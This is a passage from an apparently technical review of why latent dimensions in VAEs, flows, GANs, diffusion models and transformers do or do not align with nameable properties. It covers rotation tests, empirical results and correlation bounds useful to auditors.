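The paper's main theorem covers only part of the objective. It fixes the total KL term and the reconstruction error that would remain without noise, then optimises the noise variances and the code's local orientation directly rather than through network weights. Under these conditions, the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal at every data point in every optimum. In real training, the rest of the objective and the network's limits can move the code away from these optima, so only experiments can show how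 strong the effect is.

### Comparing diagonal and full covariances

Rolínek and colleagues trained four kinds of model on dSprites, each with five latent dimensions. Their alignment score resembles MIG, but uses the accuracy of nearest-neighbour predictors instead of mutual information. They also measured how far the decoder was from having orthogonal columns, a distance that is 1.86 for a random decoder.

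| Model | Alignment score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |

Allowing a full covariance removes most of the β-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder, which has no noise. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the two β-VAEs differ in little else. But 0.33 is still far from 1, and the standard deviation across β-VAE runs was 0.15. The effect on the decoder was also weaker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the VAE's distance from orthogonality was 1.59, against 2.11 for a random decoder.

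Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, made a similar comparison on dSprites with ten latent dimensions and several values of β. MIG and the orthogonality of the decoder both broadly increased with β when the covariances were diagonal, but neither showed a clear trend when they were full. In a linear model, where the correct solution is known, both versions fitted the data equally well, but only the diagonal one turned its axes towards the independent components. It also learned more slowly, because it had to find one of a few orientations, while the full-covariance version could use any.

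Allen's paper also replaces the small-noise approximation with an exact identity. If the encoder's Gaussian for a picture $x$ is the best possible one, its covariance $\Sigma_x$ satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\!\left[J^\top J-(x-d(z))^\top H\right]$$

where $d(z)$ is the decoder's output, $\sigma^2$ its noise variance, and $H$ contains its second derivatives. The off-diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ are the dot products between the columns of the Jacobian. A diagonal covariance can satisfy the identity only if the off-diagonal entries on the right average to zero over the codes that the noise reaches.

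This requirement is weaker than orthogonal columns at every point, because positive and negative dot products can cancel, and so can the two terms in the brackets. Allen suggests that this may explain why alignment is so inconsistent between training runs. The identity may also explain why a higher β helps. A higher β widens the noise, so the requirement applies to a larger region around each code and the regions of neighbouring pictures overlap.

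Allen then asks when a code is fully disentangled, meaning that the distribution of outputs is a product of independent one-dimensional distributions, each traced by moving along a single axis. This happens exactly when the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal everywhere and the size of each dimension's effect does not depend on the other dimensions. If the decoder and the real process behind the data both meet these conditions, produce the same distribution, and satisfy a further condition that rules out ties, the axes are unique up to order and sign. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the conditions are extra assumptions about the data.

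They are also strong assumptions. In dSprites, a sideways shift changes more pixels when the shape is large. Because the effect of horizontal position depends on size, even a code with exactly one labelled factor per axis would fail Allen's second condition.

### What a misaligned code costs

Kalinin gives the cost of a misaligned code in nats, the units of the KL term. Near a given code, treat the decoder as linear and write $P=I+J^\top J/\tau^2$ for the ideal inverse covariance of the encoder's noise, where $\tau^2$ is the decoder's effective noise variance. A diagonal encoder then costs more than an unrestricted one by

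$$\Delta=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_a\ln P_{aa}-\ln\det P\Big)$$

The penalty is zero if $P$ is diagonal. For two dimensions it equals $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho=P_{12}/\sqrt{P_{11}P_{22}}$. For the three-output decoder above, with small $\tau$, the formula gives 0.06 nats per example in the original basis and 0.82 after the 45° rotation.

Data that fall into distinct classes need a separate calculation, because the output changes abruptly where the code passes from one class to another and a linear approximation fails there. Kalinin studies an idealised VAE in which each class is a single prototype picture with a Gaussian cloud of codes. If $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between two well-separated classes, an oblique boundary costs more than one perpendicular to an axis by about

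$$-\ln\max_a|n_a|$$

For a boundary at 45° in two dimensions, this penalty is $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$ nats. The worst case in $d$ dimensions is a boundary equally inclined to every axis, with $|n_a|=1/\sqrt d$, where the penalty is $\tfrac12\ln d$, or 1.15 nats in ten dimensions. These values are limits for very distinct classes. When the classes have almost merged, the 45° penalty in two dimensions is only about 0.001 nats. The penalty has an upper limit, unlike $\Delta$, because the calculation lets the clouds change shape to suit each orientation.

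A class label need not get an axis of its own, because the penalty concerns only the direction of the boundary, and several things can vary along the same axis. Kalinin compared layouts for three equally common classes that all vary in the same continuous factor. The best layout put the classes one after another on a single axis, with the factor rising through the first class, falling through the second and rising again through the third.

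Encoding the label and the continuous factor on the same axis saves precision. That axis already needs low noise to encode the continuous factor, so adding the label takes little more than the $\ln3$ nats of information in the label itself. A label on a separate axis would need low noise there too. If the factor is uniform and the three stretches have equal length, this one dimension determines the factor exactly, but its correlation with the factor is only 1/9.

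These layouts come from optimising an idealised model, and a trained network may not learn them. Kalinin trained two-dimensional VAEs on data with three continuous factors, where a similar folded code would have been the best solution, but the networks usually suppressed the third factor or mixed it with the others. The shared axis therefore shouldn't be assumed, but plotting the property against each dimension can reveal it.

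### Large effects and named properties

In all these results, "effect" means effect on the reconstruction error. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, strengthened the link to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the uncorrelated directions along which data vary most. For a simplified objective like the one above, they proved that the axes of a linear VAE are the principal components. Something similar happens near each picture in a nonlinear VAE.

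A property is therefore likely to get its own axis if changing it moves the output at right angles to the effects of everything else, and by a different amount. The objective doesn't take into account what the property means to people. Adding one oxygen atom to a molecule can change its solubility considerably while changing its written formula by a single symbol, and a large change to the carbon skeleton can rewrite much of the formula with little effect on solubility. So there is no particular reason for solubility to follow a principal direction of the reconstruction.

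If this account is right, VAEs do well on the standard image sets because the labelled factors happen to lie along such directions, and small changes to the images should be enough to ruin the alignment. Zietlow and colleagues tested this on dSprites and Shapes3D:

1. They trained several β-VAEs on the original images and picked runs with good and bad alignment.
2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, depending only on its factors. The pattern made the images easier to reconstruct from the badly aligned code and harder to reconstruct from the well-aligned one.
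3. They trained new models on the modified images, with ten random seeds per method and as many latent dimensions as factors.

The factors stayed the same, and no pixel of a Shapes3D image changed by more than 0.175. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same maximum size. The mean MIG scores on Shapes3D were:

| Method | Original | Modified | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
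| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) is the only method in the table that is not a VAE. It learns from the time order of a sequence of images, and the modification did not reduce its alignment. SlowVAE also uses time order, but it has a VAE's encoder, and it lost most of its alignment. After the modification, the β-VAE scored close to the 0.06 that a plain autoencoder scored on the original images.

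Other results are less clear because noise alone also lowered the scores. On dSprites, the modification lowered the β-VAE's MIG from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14, probably because the noise hid factors with small effects. On Shapes3D, the modification lowered the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement from 0.73 to 0.43, and noise alone accounted for more than half of that drop. For the other three VAEs, the modification lowered the DCI score much more than noise did.

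The researchers designed the patterns to cause misalignment, so we can't infer from the experiment how often natural data cause it. They leave open whether real data have the convenient structure of the benchmarks. Their badly aligned runs on the *original* Shapes3D images resembled one another. These models encoded wall colour as the angle in a plane of two latent dimensions and the scene's orientation as the distance from the centre. Because the runs were so similar, this encoding looks like a competing solution that training reaches from some starting points, rather than a random mixture.

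### Equal effects, correlated factors and property losses

The mechanism does not determine an orientation when two factors have equally strong effects at right angles, because the columns stay orthogonal when the factors are rotated. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with a linear β-VAE on data with two factors. When the factors had the same scale, the alignment score averaged 0.51 and the orientation differed on each run. The average rose to 0.76 when one scale was 1.2 times the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times the other.

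By Kalinin's formula, a 45° rotation raises the loss by only $\ln\frac{a^2+1}{2a}$ nats when there is little noise and the scales are in the ratio $a$ to 1. That is 0.02 nats at a ratio of 1.2 and 0.08 at 1.5. Nearly equal scales may be common. In dSprites, for example, a step sideways changes about as many pixels as a step upwards, averaged over all rotations of the shapes, so this mechanism does little to make a VAE separate horizontal from vertical position.

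An auditor can look for possible ties by comparing the encoder's noise variances across dimensions. At the optimum, a dimension's noise variance is inversely proportional to the square of its effect, so two active dimensions with similar variances have similar effects. Either the underlying factors tie or the code mixes them, and in both cases a property may be spread over the two dimensions.

Correlated factors change the expectation differently, as can be worked out for a linear VAE from its link to PCA. Suppose that an object's width and height both have variance 1, affect the output equally strongly and at right angles, and have a correlation of 0.8. The principal components are then their sum, with variance 1.8, and their difference, with variance 0.2. One latent dimension encodes overall size and has a correlation of 0.95 with both width and height. The other encodes elongation and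 has correlations of 0.32 with width and −0.32 with height. An auditor who tested only width would conclude that the size dimension encodes width, but changing it would also change height. If β times the decoder's noise variance exceeds 0.2, the elongation dimension becomes passive and the code retains only size.

Unequal effects reduce the rotation but don't remove it. If width has twice the effect of height, the axes turn by about 23° instead of 45°. Nonlinear networks may behave differently, and Allen's theory does not settle whether they do, because it assumes independent factors. But even in those networks, separate axes for correlated factors would make the codes as a whole correlated, which the KL term penalises.

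Developers sometimes add a loss for predicting a property from the code, hoping to make the code easier to interpret. Kalinin analyses a VAE combined with a Gaussian process, which predicts an example's property from those of examples with nearby codes. The prediction depends only on distances between codes, and rotation preserves distances, so this loss does not favour any axis. Losses that use a linear predictor or an ordinary neural network do not favour one either, because the linear predictor or the network's first layer can undo a rotation. Such a loss should therefore make the property easier to recover from the whole code, but not necessarily from a single dimension.

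The loss does change what the code retains. In Kalinin's analysis, factors that do not help predict the property become passive sooner. In an experiment on MNIST, the property was average image brightness. Giving brightness more weight brought images of similar brightness closer together in the code, but eventually made the digits harder to tell apart and the reconstructions worse.

It also matters whether the predictor receives the encoder's means or the noisy codes. With noisy codes, noise along the property's direction increases the prediction error, so the property acts like an additional decoder output. If the prediction loss has enough weight, this could become the largest effect, and the diagonal covariance should then favour an axis along that direction. With means, there is no such pressure, and Kalinin points out that a factor can then survive in the means with a spread smaller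 than the encoder's noise. The predictor can use this factor, but the decoder hardly can because it receives only noisy codes. An auditor would find a correlation between the property and the means, yet moving the code by the same small amount would barely change the output.

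## Testing whether the axes are special in other generative models

A VAE tends to favour certain axes because its encoder adds independent noise to each latent dimension. Most other generative models have no such encoder, but other parts of their design or training may favour some axes. To test for this without knowing the cause, one can rotate the code and check whether it then matches some target less well. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) ran such a test on image classifiers, and later studies applied it to language models and brain recordings.

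### The random-rotation test

The target can be either a set of measured properties or the codes that a second, independently trained model produces for the same inputs. The steps below follow *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026).

1. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets. For each target variable, find the latent dimension with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, on the training set.
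2. Compute the correlations of these matched pairs on the test set and average them. This is the matching score in the model's own basis.
3. Draw a random rotation matrix $Q$, with all orientations equally likely. A rotation turns the code through fixed angles in a set of perpendicular planes, and $Q^\alpha$ multiplies each angle by $\alpha$. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the rotated code as $\alpha$ rises from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation).
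4. Repeat step 3 with other random rotations and average the curves.
5. Search for the rotation with the highest score by gradient-based optimisation, use the validation set to decide when to stop, and score the result on the test set.

In symbols, the score for $d$ target variables is

$$s=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j\,\rho_{\text{test}}(X_{i(j)},Y_j),\qquad i(j)=\arg\max_i\left|\rho_{\text{train}}(X_i,Y_j)\right|$$

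where $X_i$ is a latent dimension, $Y_j$ a target variable, $\rho$ a correlation and $\sigma_j$ the sign of the training correlation. A rotation changes neither the distances between codes nor what a linear regression on the whole code can predict, so any change in the score comes from the axes.

The size of the change depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a code has ten independent dimensions with equal variance, and one of them equals the property. The score is 1 in the model's own basis. After a full random rotation, the best of the ten axes still has an average correlation of about 0.61 with the property. With 1,000 dimensions, the average is about 0.11. So a correlation of 0.6 in a small code is not good evidence of a special axis, because an arbitrary axis might have a correlation just as high.

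If the score drops as $\alpha$ rises, the model's own axes match the target better than arbitrary axes do, although the match may still be poor.

A flat curve means that the model's axes are no better than arbitrary ones for this target. If the best rotation scores well, the code contains the property along a direction that is not an axis. If even the best rotation scores badly, no weighted sum of the dimensions predicts the property, so either the code lacks it or the relationship is nonlinear.

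When the best rotation scores higher than the model's own basis, some other set of perpendicular axes matches the target better. For a single property, the best score can be found without a search. A rotation can point one axis in any direction, so the best score is the multiple correlation from a linear regression of the property on the whole code. With several properties, the axes have to stay perpendicular, which can lower the best score.

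Rotation can also raise the score. In the earlier example of two factors encoded at 45° with some noise, each dimension has a correlation of 0.61 with each factor, which is the lowest score for any orientation. A random rotation raises it to 0.78 on average, and the best rotation raises it to 0.87.

De Varda and colleagues distinguish two senses in which an axis can be special. It may recur in independently trained models, or it may match a property that people can name. The same procedure can test either, depending on the target, but neither implies the other. Most audits concern the second.

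An auditor should again remove passive dimensions first, because rotation would mix their noise into the active ones. Ten rotations were enough for de Varda and colleagues, who compared a dozen models, but for a single model they cannot give a $p$-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, so several hundred would be better. A code whose axes are its principal components can beat a random rotation for that reason alone, so it is worth scoring the principal components as well.

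### Twelve language models

In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each token (a word or part of a word) has a vector called the residual stream. Every block reads this vector and adds its output to it. No activation function acts on the residual stream directly, and adjusting the weight matrices that read from it and write to it can largely compensate for a rotation. Many researchers have therefore assumed that its axes are arbitrary.

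De Varda and colleagues tested this assumption on 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of LLaMA-3.2, and one each of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. The models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention mechanism. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens, then averaged the scores over layers. They left out the first token, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens had far larger activations than the rest in most models and inflated the results.

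The first target was another language model. The researchers used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a copy of itself trained from a different seed. The average score was 0.27 in the models' own bases and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) is small, but it was positive for all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score about as much as it did for the other pairs.

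The second target was brain activity, recorded in two experiments while nine people read the same sentences in a scanner. The researchers matched each small region of the brain's language areas to a single model unit. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, again for every model. These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable regions, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of about 0.1.

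The linguistic features are closest to what an auditor would test. Three are yes-or-no labels for whether a made-up word has the right ending, a sentence is grammatical, or a phrase names the right category ("caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "caterpillars, and other gems"). The other two are sets of ratings for 13,372 words, covering six senses and three emotional dimensions.

| Feature | Own basis minus random rotation | Models with a positive difference | Score of the best rotation |
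|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The pattern held across layers. The researchers looked at four depths for each of the eight targets, and the average difference was positive in all 32 cases and significant in 28. But the best rotation beat the model's own basis for every model and every target. The researchers therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are better than arbitrary ones but far from the best available.

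The large gap between the models' own axes and the best rotation is not very surprising. For a single label, the highest correlation a rotation can achieve is the multiple correlation, and a weighted sum of hundreds of units will usually predict a label better than any one unit. The gap did not depend on giving each feature its own rotation, since one shared rotation for all the features did equally well. But the features comprise only 23 target variables, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room for 23 nearly perpendicular directions.

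In every model, a linear regression that predicted the features put more of its weight on a few units in the model's own basis than in a randomly rotated one. A property may therefore involve relatively few units even when no single unit tracks it.

The researchers compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, at five sizes and 29 points in training. The difference between the models' own bases and rotated ones averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significant, and 0.014 by the end, so training produces most of the effect. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens.

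Two models can encode the same features and still have a low matching score. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by mixing several features in each unit. If one network has a unit for each feature and another has units that mix $n$ features equally, the correlation between the best-matched units falls by a factor of $\sqrt n$, to at most 0.58 with three features per unit. The score also falls if both networks mix features in pairs but the pairs differ.

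The same paper trained small networks with 64 possible features and 8, 16 or 32 units. Two seeds usually arranged their shared features differently, and almost no unit's mixture of features had a correlation above 0.5 with its best match. Matching the features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the units gave much higher scores for the networks with 16 and 32 units, but not for those with 8, which shared few features. Rotation alone cannot undo superposition, because $n$ dimensions have only $n$ perpendicular axes. Other methods may therefore find more in a code than the best rotation in the test does.

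### Activation functions and optimisers

Most networks apply an activation function, such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), to each unit separately. The next layer cannot simply undo a rotation applied to the units before this step, so activation functions are an obvious possible source of special axes.

The early evidence came from image classifiers. Khosla and Williams compared networks that differed in random seed, architecture or training data. In each case, the matching score fell gradually as they rotated one of the two networks, in both early and late layers. Their score limits how often the same unit can serve as a match. Without this limit, a very wide network can appear similar to everything. For example, two uncorrelated networks can both match a third perfectly if it contains the units of both.

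In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across people, across networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. De Varda and colleagues note that the axes of these vision and hearing networks came much closer to the best rotation than those of language models did. The result does not apply directly to generators, because a classifier has to produce categories that people chose.

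Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, 2025) tested whether special axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small image classifiers with an extra objective that either raised or lowered their match with a reference network. Those with the higher match classified images more accurately, at every layer. This is weak evidence about the axes, because the matching score also depends on the overall arrangement of the codes. Lowering the score may have removed useful information as well as changing the orientation.

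Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the role of the activation function more directly, by moving its axes. The method works like a spotlight that sweeps around a room:

1. Choose two of the directions that the activation function treats differently from the others.
2. Rotate a direction $\hat b(\theta)$ through a full circle in the plane that contains both.
3. At each angle, count the codes within a cone around $\hat b(\theta)$:

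$$f(\theta)=\frac{\text{number of codes with }\hat d\cdot\hat b(\theta)\ge\epsilon}{\text{total number of codes}}$$

Here $\hat d$ is a code scaled to length 1. With $\epsilon=0.9$, the cone extends about 26° from its centre. If the codes cluster around the chosen directions, $f$ peaks each time the cone passes one of them, whereas $f$ stays flat if the codes are spread evenly.

Bird trained autoencoders on small images, using activation functions whose special directions mostly differed from the axes of the individual units. The experiments left out other possible causes of special axes, such as normalisation layers and optimisers that treat each weight separately. After training, the codes clustered around the activation function's special directions, but hardly at all around the units' own axes or random directions. Before training, they did not cluster around the activation function's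 directions. Because the clusters moved with the activation function, this is good causal evidence that activation functions can make axes special, at least in small, fully connected networks.

The clustering was uneven, with some planes containing most of the codes and many containing hardly any. Bird also found a few directions that seemed to respond to sky and water, vehicles or eyes. These examples were hand-picked and their labels are subjective, so they are only weak evidence that the axes match properties people can name.

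Activation functions are probably not the only reason axes become special. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, predicted one person's brain activity from several image models, then repeated the prediction with only the most useful units. In some vision transformers, a small set of units predicted brain activity much better in the model's own basis than after a random rotation, and as well as the same number of principal components. These units were layer outputs with no activation function. With the same architecture, the effect was stronger after self-supervised training or training with text captions than after ordinary classification training.

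One likely explanation is Adam, a common optimiser that scales the update of each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Unlike ordinary gradient descent, Adam treats a rotated network differently from the original. The axes may therefore not be arbitrary even when rotation leaves the training objective unchanged, so an auditor should check the optimiser too. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way Adam could affect the residual stream. An axis that receives most of its input from a few units that do have activation functions may come to respond to the same things as those units.

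Those units are the neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each block that process every token separately. An activation function acts on each neuron, which gives more reason to expect special axes there than in the residual stream. But a neuron can respond more strongly to a property than a random direction does and still respond to several unrelated things. Anyone auditing a transformer should test the MLP neurons and the residual stream separately.

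### Normalising flows

A normalising flow's invertible network gives every picture exactly one code, with as many dimensions as the picture. Training maximises the likelihood of the data. With the usual standard Gaussian prior, rotating the code does not change this likelihood.

*From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) trained flows on small photographs of faces, each with 2,352 values, and compared runs with different seeds. For each latent dimension, it measured the direction in which that dimension changes the picture. It called a dimension stable if the average squared cosine between this direction and that of its match in the other run was at least 0.5, which is an angle of roughly 45° or less. The plain flow had no stable dimensions.

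Their entropy-ordered flow adds a penalty to the objective:

$$\mathcal L_H=\sum_i\ln\|J_i\|-\ln|\det J|$$

Here $J_i$ is the $i$th column of the decoder's Jacobian $J$. As in the account of VAE noise, the penalty is zero only if these columns are perpendicular. With a suitable weight on this penalty, pairs of runs shared 121 stable dimensions on average, and 154 after longer training, in clear contrast to the plain flow. Pairs of runs of the best VAE shared about 16, but this count is not directly comparable because the VAE had only 32 dimensions in total.

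The network also needs enough freedom to find the preferred orientation. In shorter training runs, flows with twelve learnable matrices for mixing the dimensions had about 47 stable dimensions. Flows with only the last matrix learnable had 9, and flows with none learnable had about 3. An orthogonality penalty in the training code therefore does not guarantee stable axes.

Stable axes may also not be the ones an auditor wants, because dimensions that recur in every run may describe something other than the labelled factors. Reducing the penalty tenfold cut the number of stable dimensions from 121 to 25 but raised a score based on labelled facial attributes from 0.72 to 1.00. The plain flow scored 0.00. On Shapes3D, the flow with the stronger penalty had a higher DCI score than β-TCVAE (0.52 against 0.42) but a lower MIG (0.15 against 0.31). On dSprites, its MIG was 0.14 and its DCI score only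 0.07.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random noise into pictures, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The input noise usually follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The training loss depends on this noise only through the generated pictures, so the rotation argument also applies to GANs. There is also no encoder whose noise could favour an orientation. Unless the optimiser has a strong effect, the axes of the input noise should be close to arbitrary.

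Developers can change this by adding a penalty. Galperin and Köthe point to two for GANs. One discourages off-diagonal entries in the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of one latent dimension depends on another. The other encourages the columns of the generator's Jacobian to be perpendicular.

StyleGAN-type generators have a second set of codes, called style channels, besides the input noise. A network transforms the noise, and learned linear maps convert the result into these channels. Each channel is a number that scales one feature map, a grid of values in an intermediate layer. An activation function later acts on each feature map separately, so one cannot rotate the style channels freely. Bird's results suggest that the axes of the style channels are more likely to be special than those of the input noise. However, a feature map may encode a texture or a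 small patch of the picture, so a style channel need not match a property such as age or pose.

Testing a GAN against a second model is awkward. A GAN without an encoder does not assign codes to existing pictures, so two GANs have no common set of inputs. It is easier to use measured properties as the target. An auditor can sample many codes, generate the pictures, measure their properties and run the rotation test on both the input noise and the style channels of the same pictures, then compare the two curves.

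### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates new ones by starting from pure Gaussian noise and removing it in many steps. If sampling adds no further randomness, the initial noise determines the picture and so serves as a latent code. Its distribution is the same in every direction, as in a GAN. But training adds noise directly to the picture, so each latent dimension corresponds to one colour channel of one pixel, and the model cannot rotate these dimensions.

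Diffusion models provide an extreme case of axes that recur across models without matching a useful property. In a perfectly trained model, the path from noise to picture depends only on the data and the noise schedule. Two such models that share both would therefore assign the same code to each picture, and the random-rotation test would show a steep drop. But there is no reason to expect the noise at a single pixel to track a person's pose or an object's type. Real models only approximate this ideal, but an auditor should not take agreement between two diffusion models as a sign that their latent dimensions have readable meanings.

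Many diffusion models work on the compressed code of an autoencoder instead of the pixels. The initial noise then has the same axes as that code. If the autoencoder is a VAE with a very small weight β on the KL term, the VAE's own noise does little to orient these axes, as Rolínek and colleagues found for low β.

The intermediate layers of the denoising network are a better place to look for special axes. Activation functions act on their channels, and Adam may also have an effect, so they resemble the neurons and residual stream of a transformer. These layers produce different values at every denoising step, so the test should compare codes from the same step. It should also treat image position separately from channel, since a property may affect one channel at many positions.

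### What to expect before testing

The table gives a reasonable starting expectation for whether a latent dimension will match, one-to-one, a property that an auditor has chosen in advance. The expectations for GANs, diffusion models and MLP neurons are based mainly on reasoning about the architecture, while those for the other families also use direct measurements.

| Model and code | What could make the axes special | Expected alignment with a chosen property |
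|---|---|---|
| VAE with a separate variance per dimension | Independent encoder noise | Moderate if the property has a large and distinct effect on the reconstruction, otherwise low |
| GAN, input noise | Only the optimiser or an added penalty | Very low |
| GAN, style channels | Activation functions on the feature maps | Low to moderate |
| Normalising flow, standard objective | Nothing in the objective | Very low |
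| Normalising flow with an orthogonality penalty | Perpendicular effects on the output | Low to moderate, even if the axes recur across runs |
| Diffusion model, initial noise | The pixel grid, or the axes of an autoencoder | Very low for properties of the whole picture |
| Diffusion model, intermediate layers | Activation functions and probably the optimiser | Low to moderate |
| Transformer, residual stream | Probably the optimiser and input from MLP neurons | Low, though slightly better than for random axes |
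| Transformer, MLP neurons | Activation functions | Low to moderate, with many neurons responding to several things |

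## How a latent code can carry a property that no single dimension shows

In most of the models in the table, a property chosen in advance is unlikely to have a latent dimension of its own. The code may still contain the property, either spread over hundreds of dimensions or encoded in how a few of them combine. In both cases an auditor may see no clear correlation with any single dimension, but looking for a better linear direction helps only when the property is spread over many dimensions.

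### A property spread over many dimensions

Suppose that the latent dimensions are uncorrelated with one another, as independent dimensions are, and that each dimension and the property $y$ have variance 1. Let $r_j$ be the correlation between $z_j$ and $y$. The best linear predictor of $y$ is then $\sum_j r_jz_j$, because no dimension duplicates what another one predicts. The variance of this sum is the share of $y$'s variance that it explains, so

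$$R^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}r_j^2$$

where $R$ is the multiple correlation of $y$ with the whole code. If all $d$ dimensions contribute equally, each has a correlation of $R/\sqrt d$ with the property, positive or negative.

With $R=0.9$ and $d=256$, each dimension's correlation with the property has magnitude $0.9/16\approx0.056$. A linear regression on the whole code explains 81% of the variance, while each dimension alone explains 0.3%. An auditor who tests the dimensions one at a time on a few hundred examples would usually miss all of them.

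An exactly even spread makes the largest correlation as small as it can be, $R/\sqrt d$. If the property lies along a random direction, as after a random rotation, the largest of the 256 correlations is about 0.17 on average. *Statistical properties of large data sets with linear latent features* (Fleig and Nemenman, 2021) shows that the correlation between two random linear mixtures of $m$ independent features follows a symmetric beta distribution between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$. By symmetry, the same holds for one random mixture and one fixed axis. For 256 features the standard deviation is 0.0625, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.056 again.

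The equation also gives a minimum for how many dimensions are involved. If no correlation exceeds $r_{\max}$, at least $R^2/r_{\max}^2$ uncorrelated dimensions must contribute.

### When every correlation is exactly zero

An even spread makes the correlations small, but it cannot make them all zero. If every latent dimension has zero correlation with the property, no linear predictor does better than a constant. To see why, take any weighted sum $w^\top z$. Its covariance with $y$ is $\sum_jw_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_j,y)=0$, so the expected squared error of predicting $y$ from it, with the best intercept, is

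$$\mathrm{Var}(y-w^\top z)=\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(w^\top z)\;\ge\;\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

The proof makes no assumption about how the dimensions correlate with one another.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for categorical properties, such as the shape in a picture. No linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss if and only if all the categories have the same mean code. The means are equal exactly when every dimension has zero covariance with every category's yes-or-no indicator. Equal means rule out a better linear predictor because replacing each code with its category's mean cannot increase a linear predictor's average loss. If the means are equal, the predictor then gives every example the same output, so a constant predictor does at least as well.

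Suppose three equally common shapes are labelled 1, 2 and 3, and the average of $z_1$ is 0 for the first, 1 for the second and 0 for the third. The correlation between $z_1$ and the label is zero, although $z_1$ helps to identify the second shape. An auditor should therefore test each category separately, using its own indicator.

The result may not hold for classification accuracy, which is not a convex loss. Suppose $z_1$ is −1 for 90% of the examples in category A and 9 for the rest, and category B has the same values with opposite signs. Both categories have a mean of zero, so $z_1$ has zero correlation with category, but its sign gives the right category 90% of the time. This requires a very skewed distribution, and a rank correlation would reveal the relationship because it ignores the size of the outliers.

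### Small correlations and correlated dimensions

In practice an auditor can show only that the correlations are small. How much this restricts a linear code depends on the number of dimensions and on how they correlate with one another. Let $r$ be the vector of the correlations $r_j$, and let $C$ be the correlation matrix of the latent dimensions, with smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$. Then

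$$R^2=r^\top C^{-1}r\;\le\;\frac{\|r\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

if no correlation exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. For uncorrelated dimensions, $\lambda_{\min}=1$. With ten of them and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the multiple correlation is at most 0.16, so a linear code for the property is practically ruled out. With 256, it can still be as high as 0.8. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.1, the limit for ten dimensions rises to 0.5, and for 256 it is above 1 and so excludes nothing.

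A small $\lambda_{\min}$ means that some weighted sum of the dimensions hardly varies, and the property may correlate strongly with that sum. For example, two dimensions that correlate at 0.99 with each other might correlate at 0.05 and −0.05 with the property. Their difference has a variance of only 0.02, but its correlation with the property is $0.1/\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.71$.

Estimates of $\lambda_{\min}$ from a limited sample are too small. For example, 256 uncorrelated dimensions measured on 1,000 examples have a smallest estimated eigenvalue of about 0.24 instead of 1, according to the standard formula that Fleig and Nemenman use for pure noise. This makes the limit on $R$ about twice as high as it should be, which errs on the cautious side.

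A zero correlation on one dimension restricts the code much less than zeros on all of them. The other dimensions may determine the property completely, and the tested dimension may itself be part of the code. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let $y=z_1-2z_2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1,y)=1-2\cdot0.5=0$$

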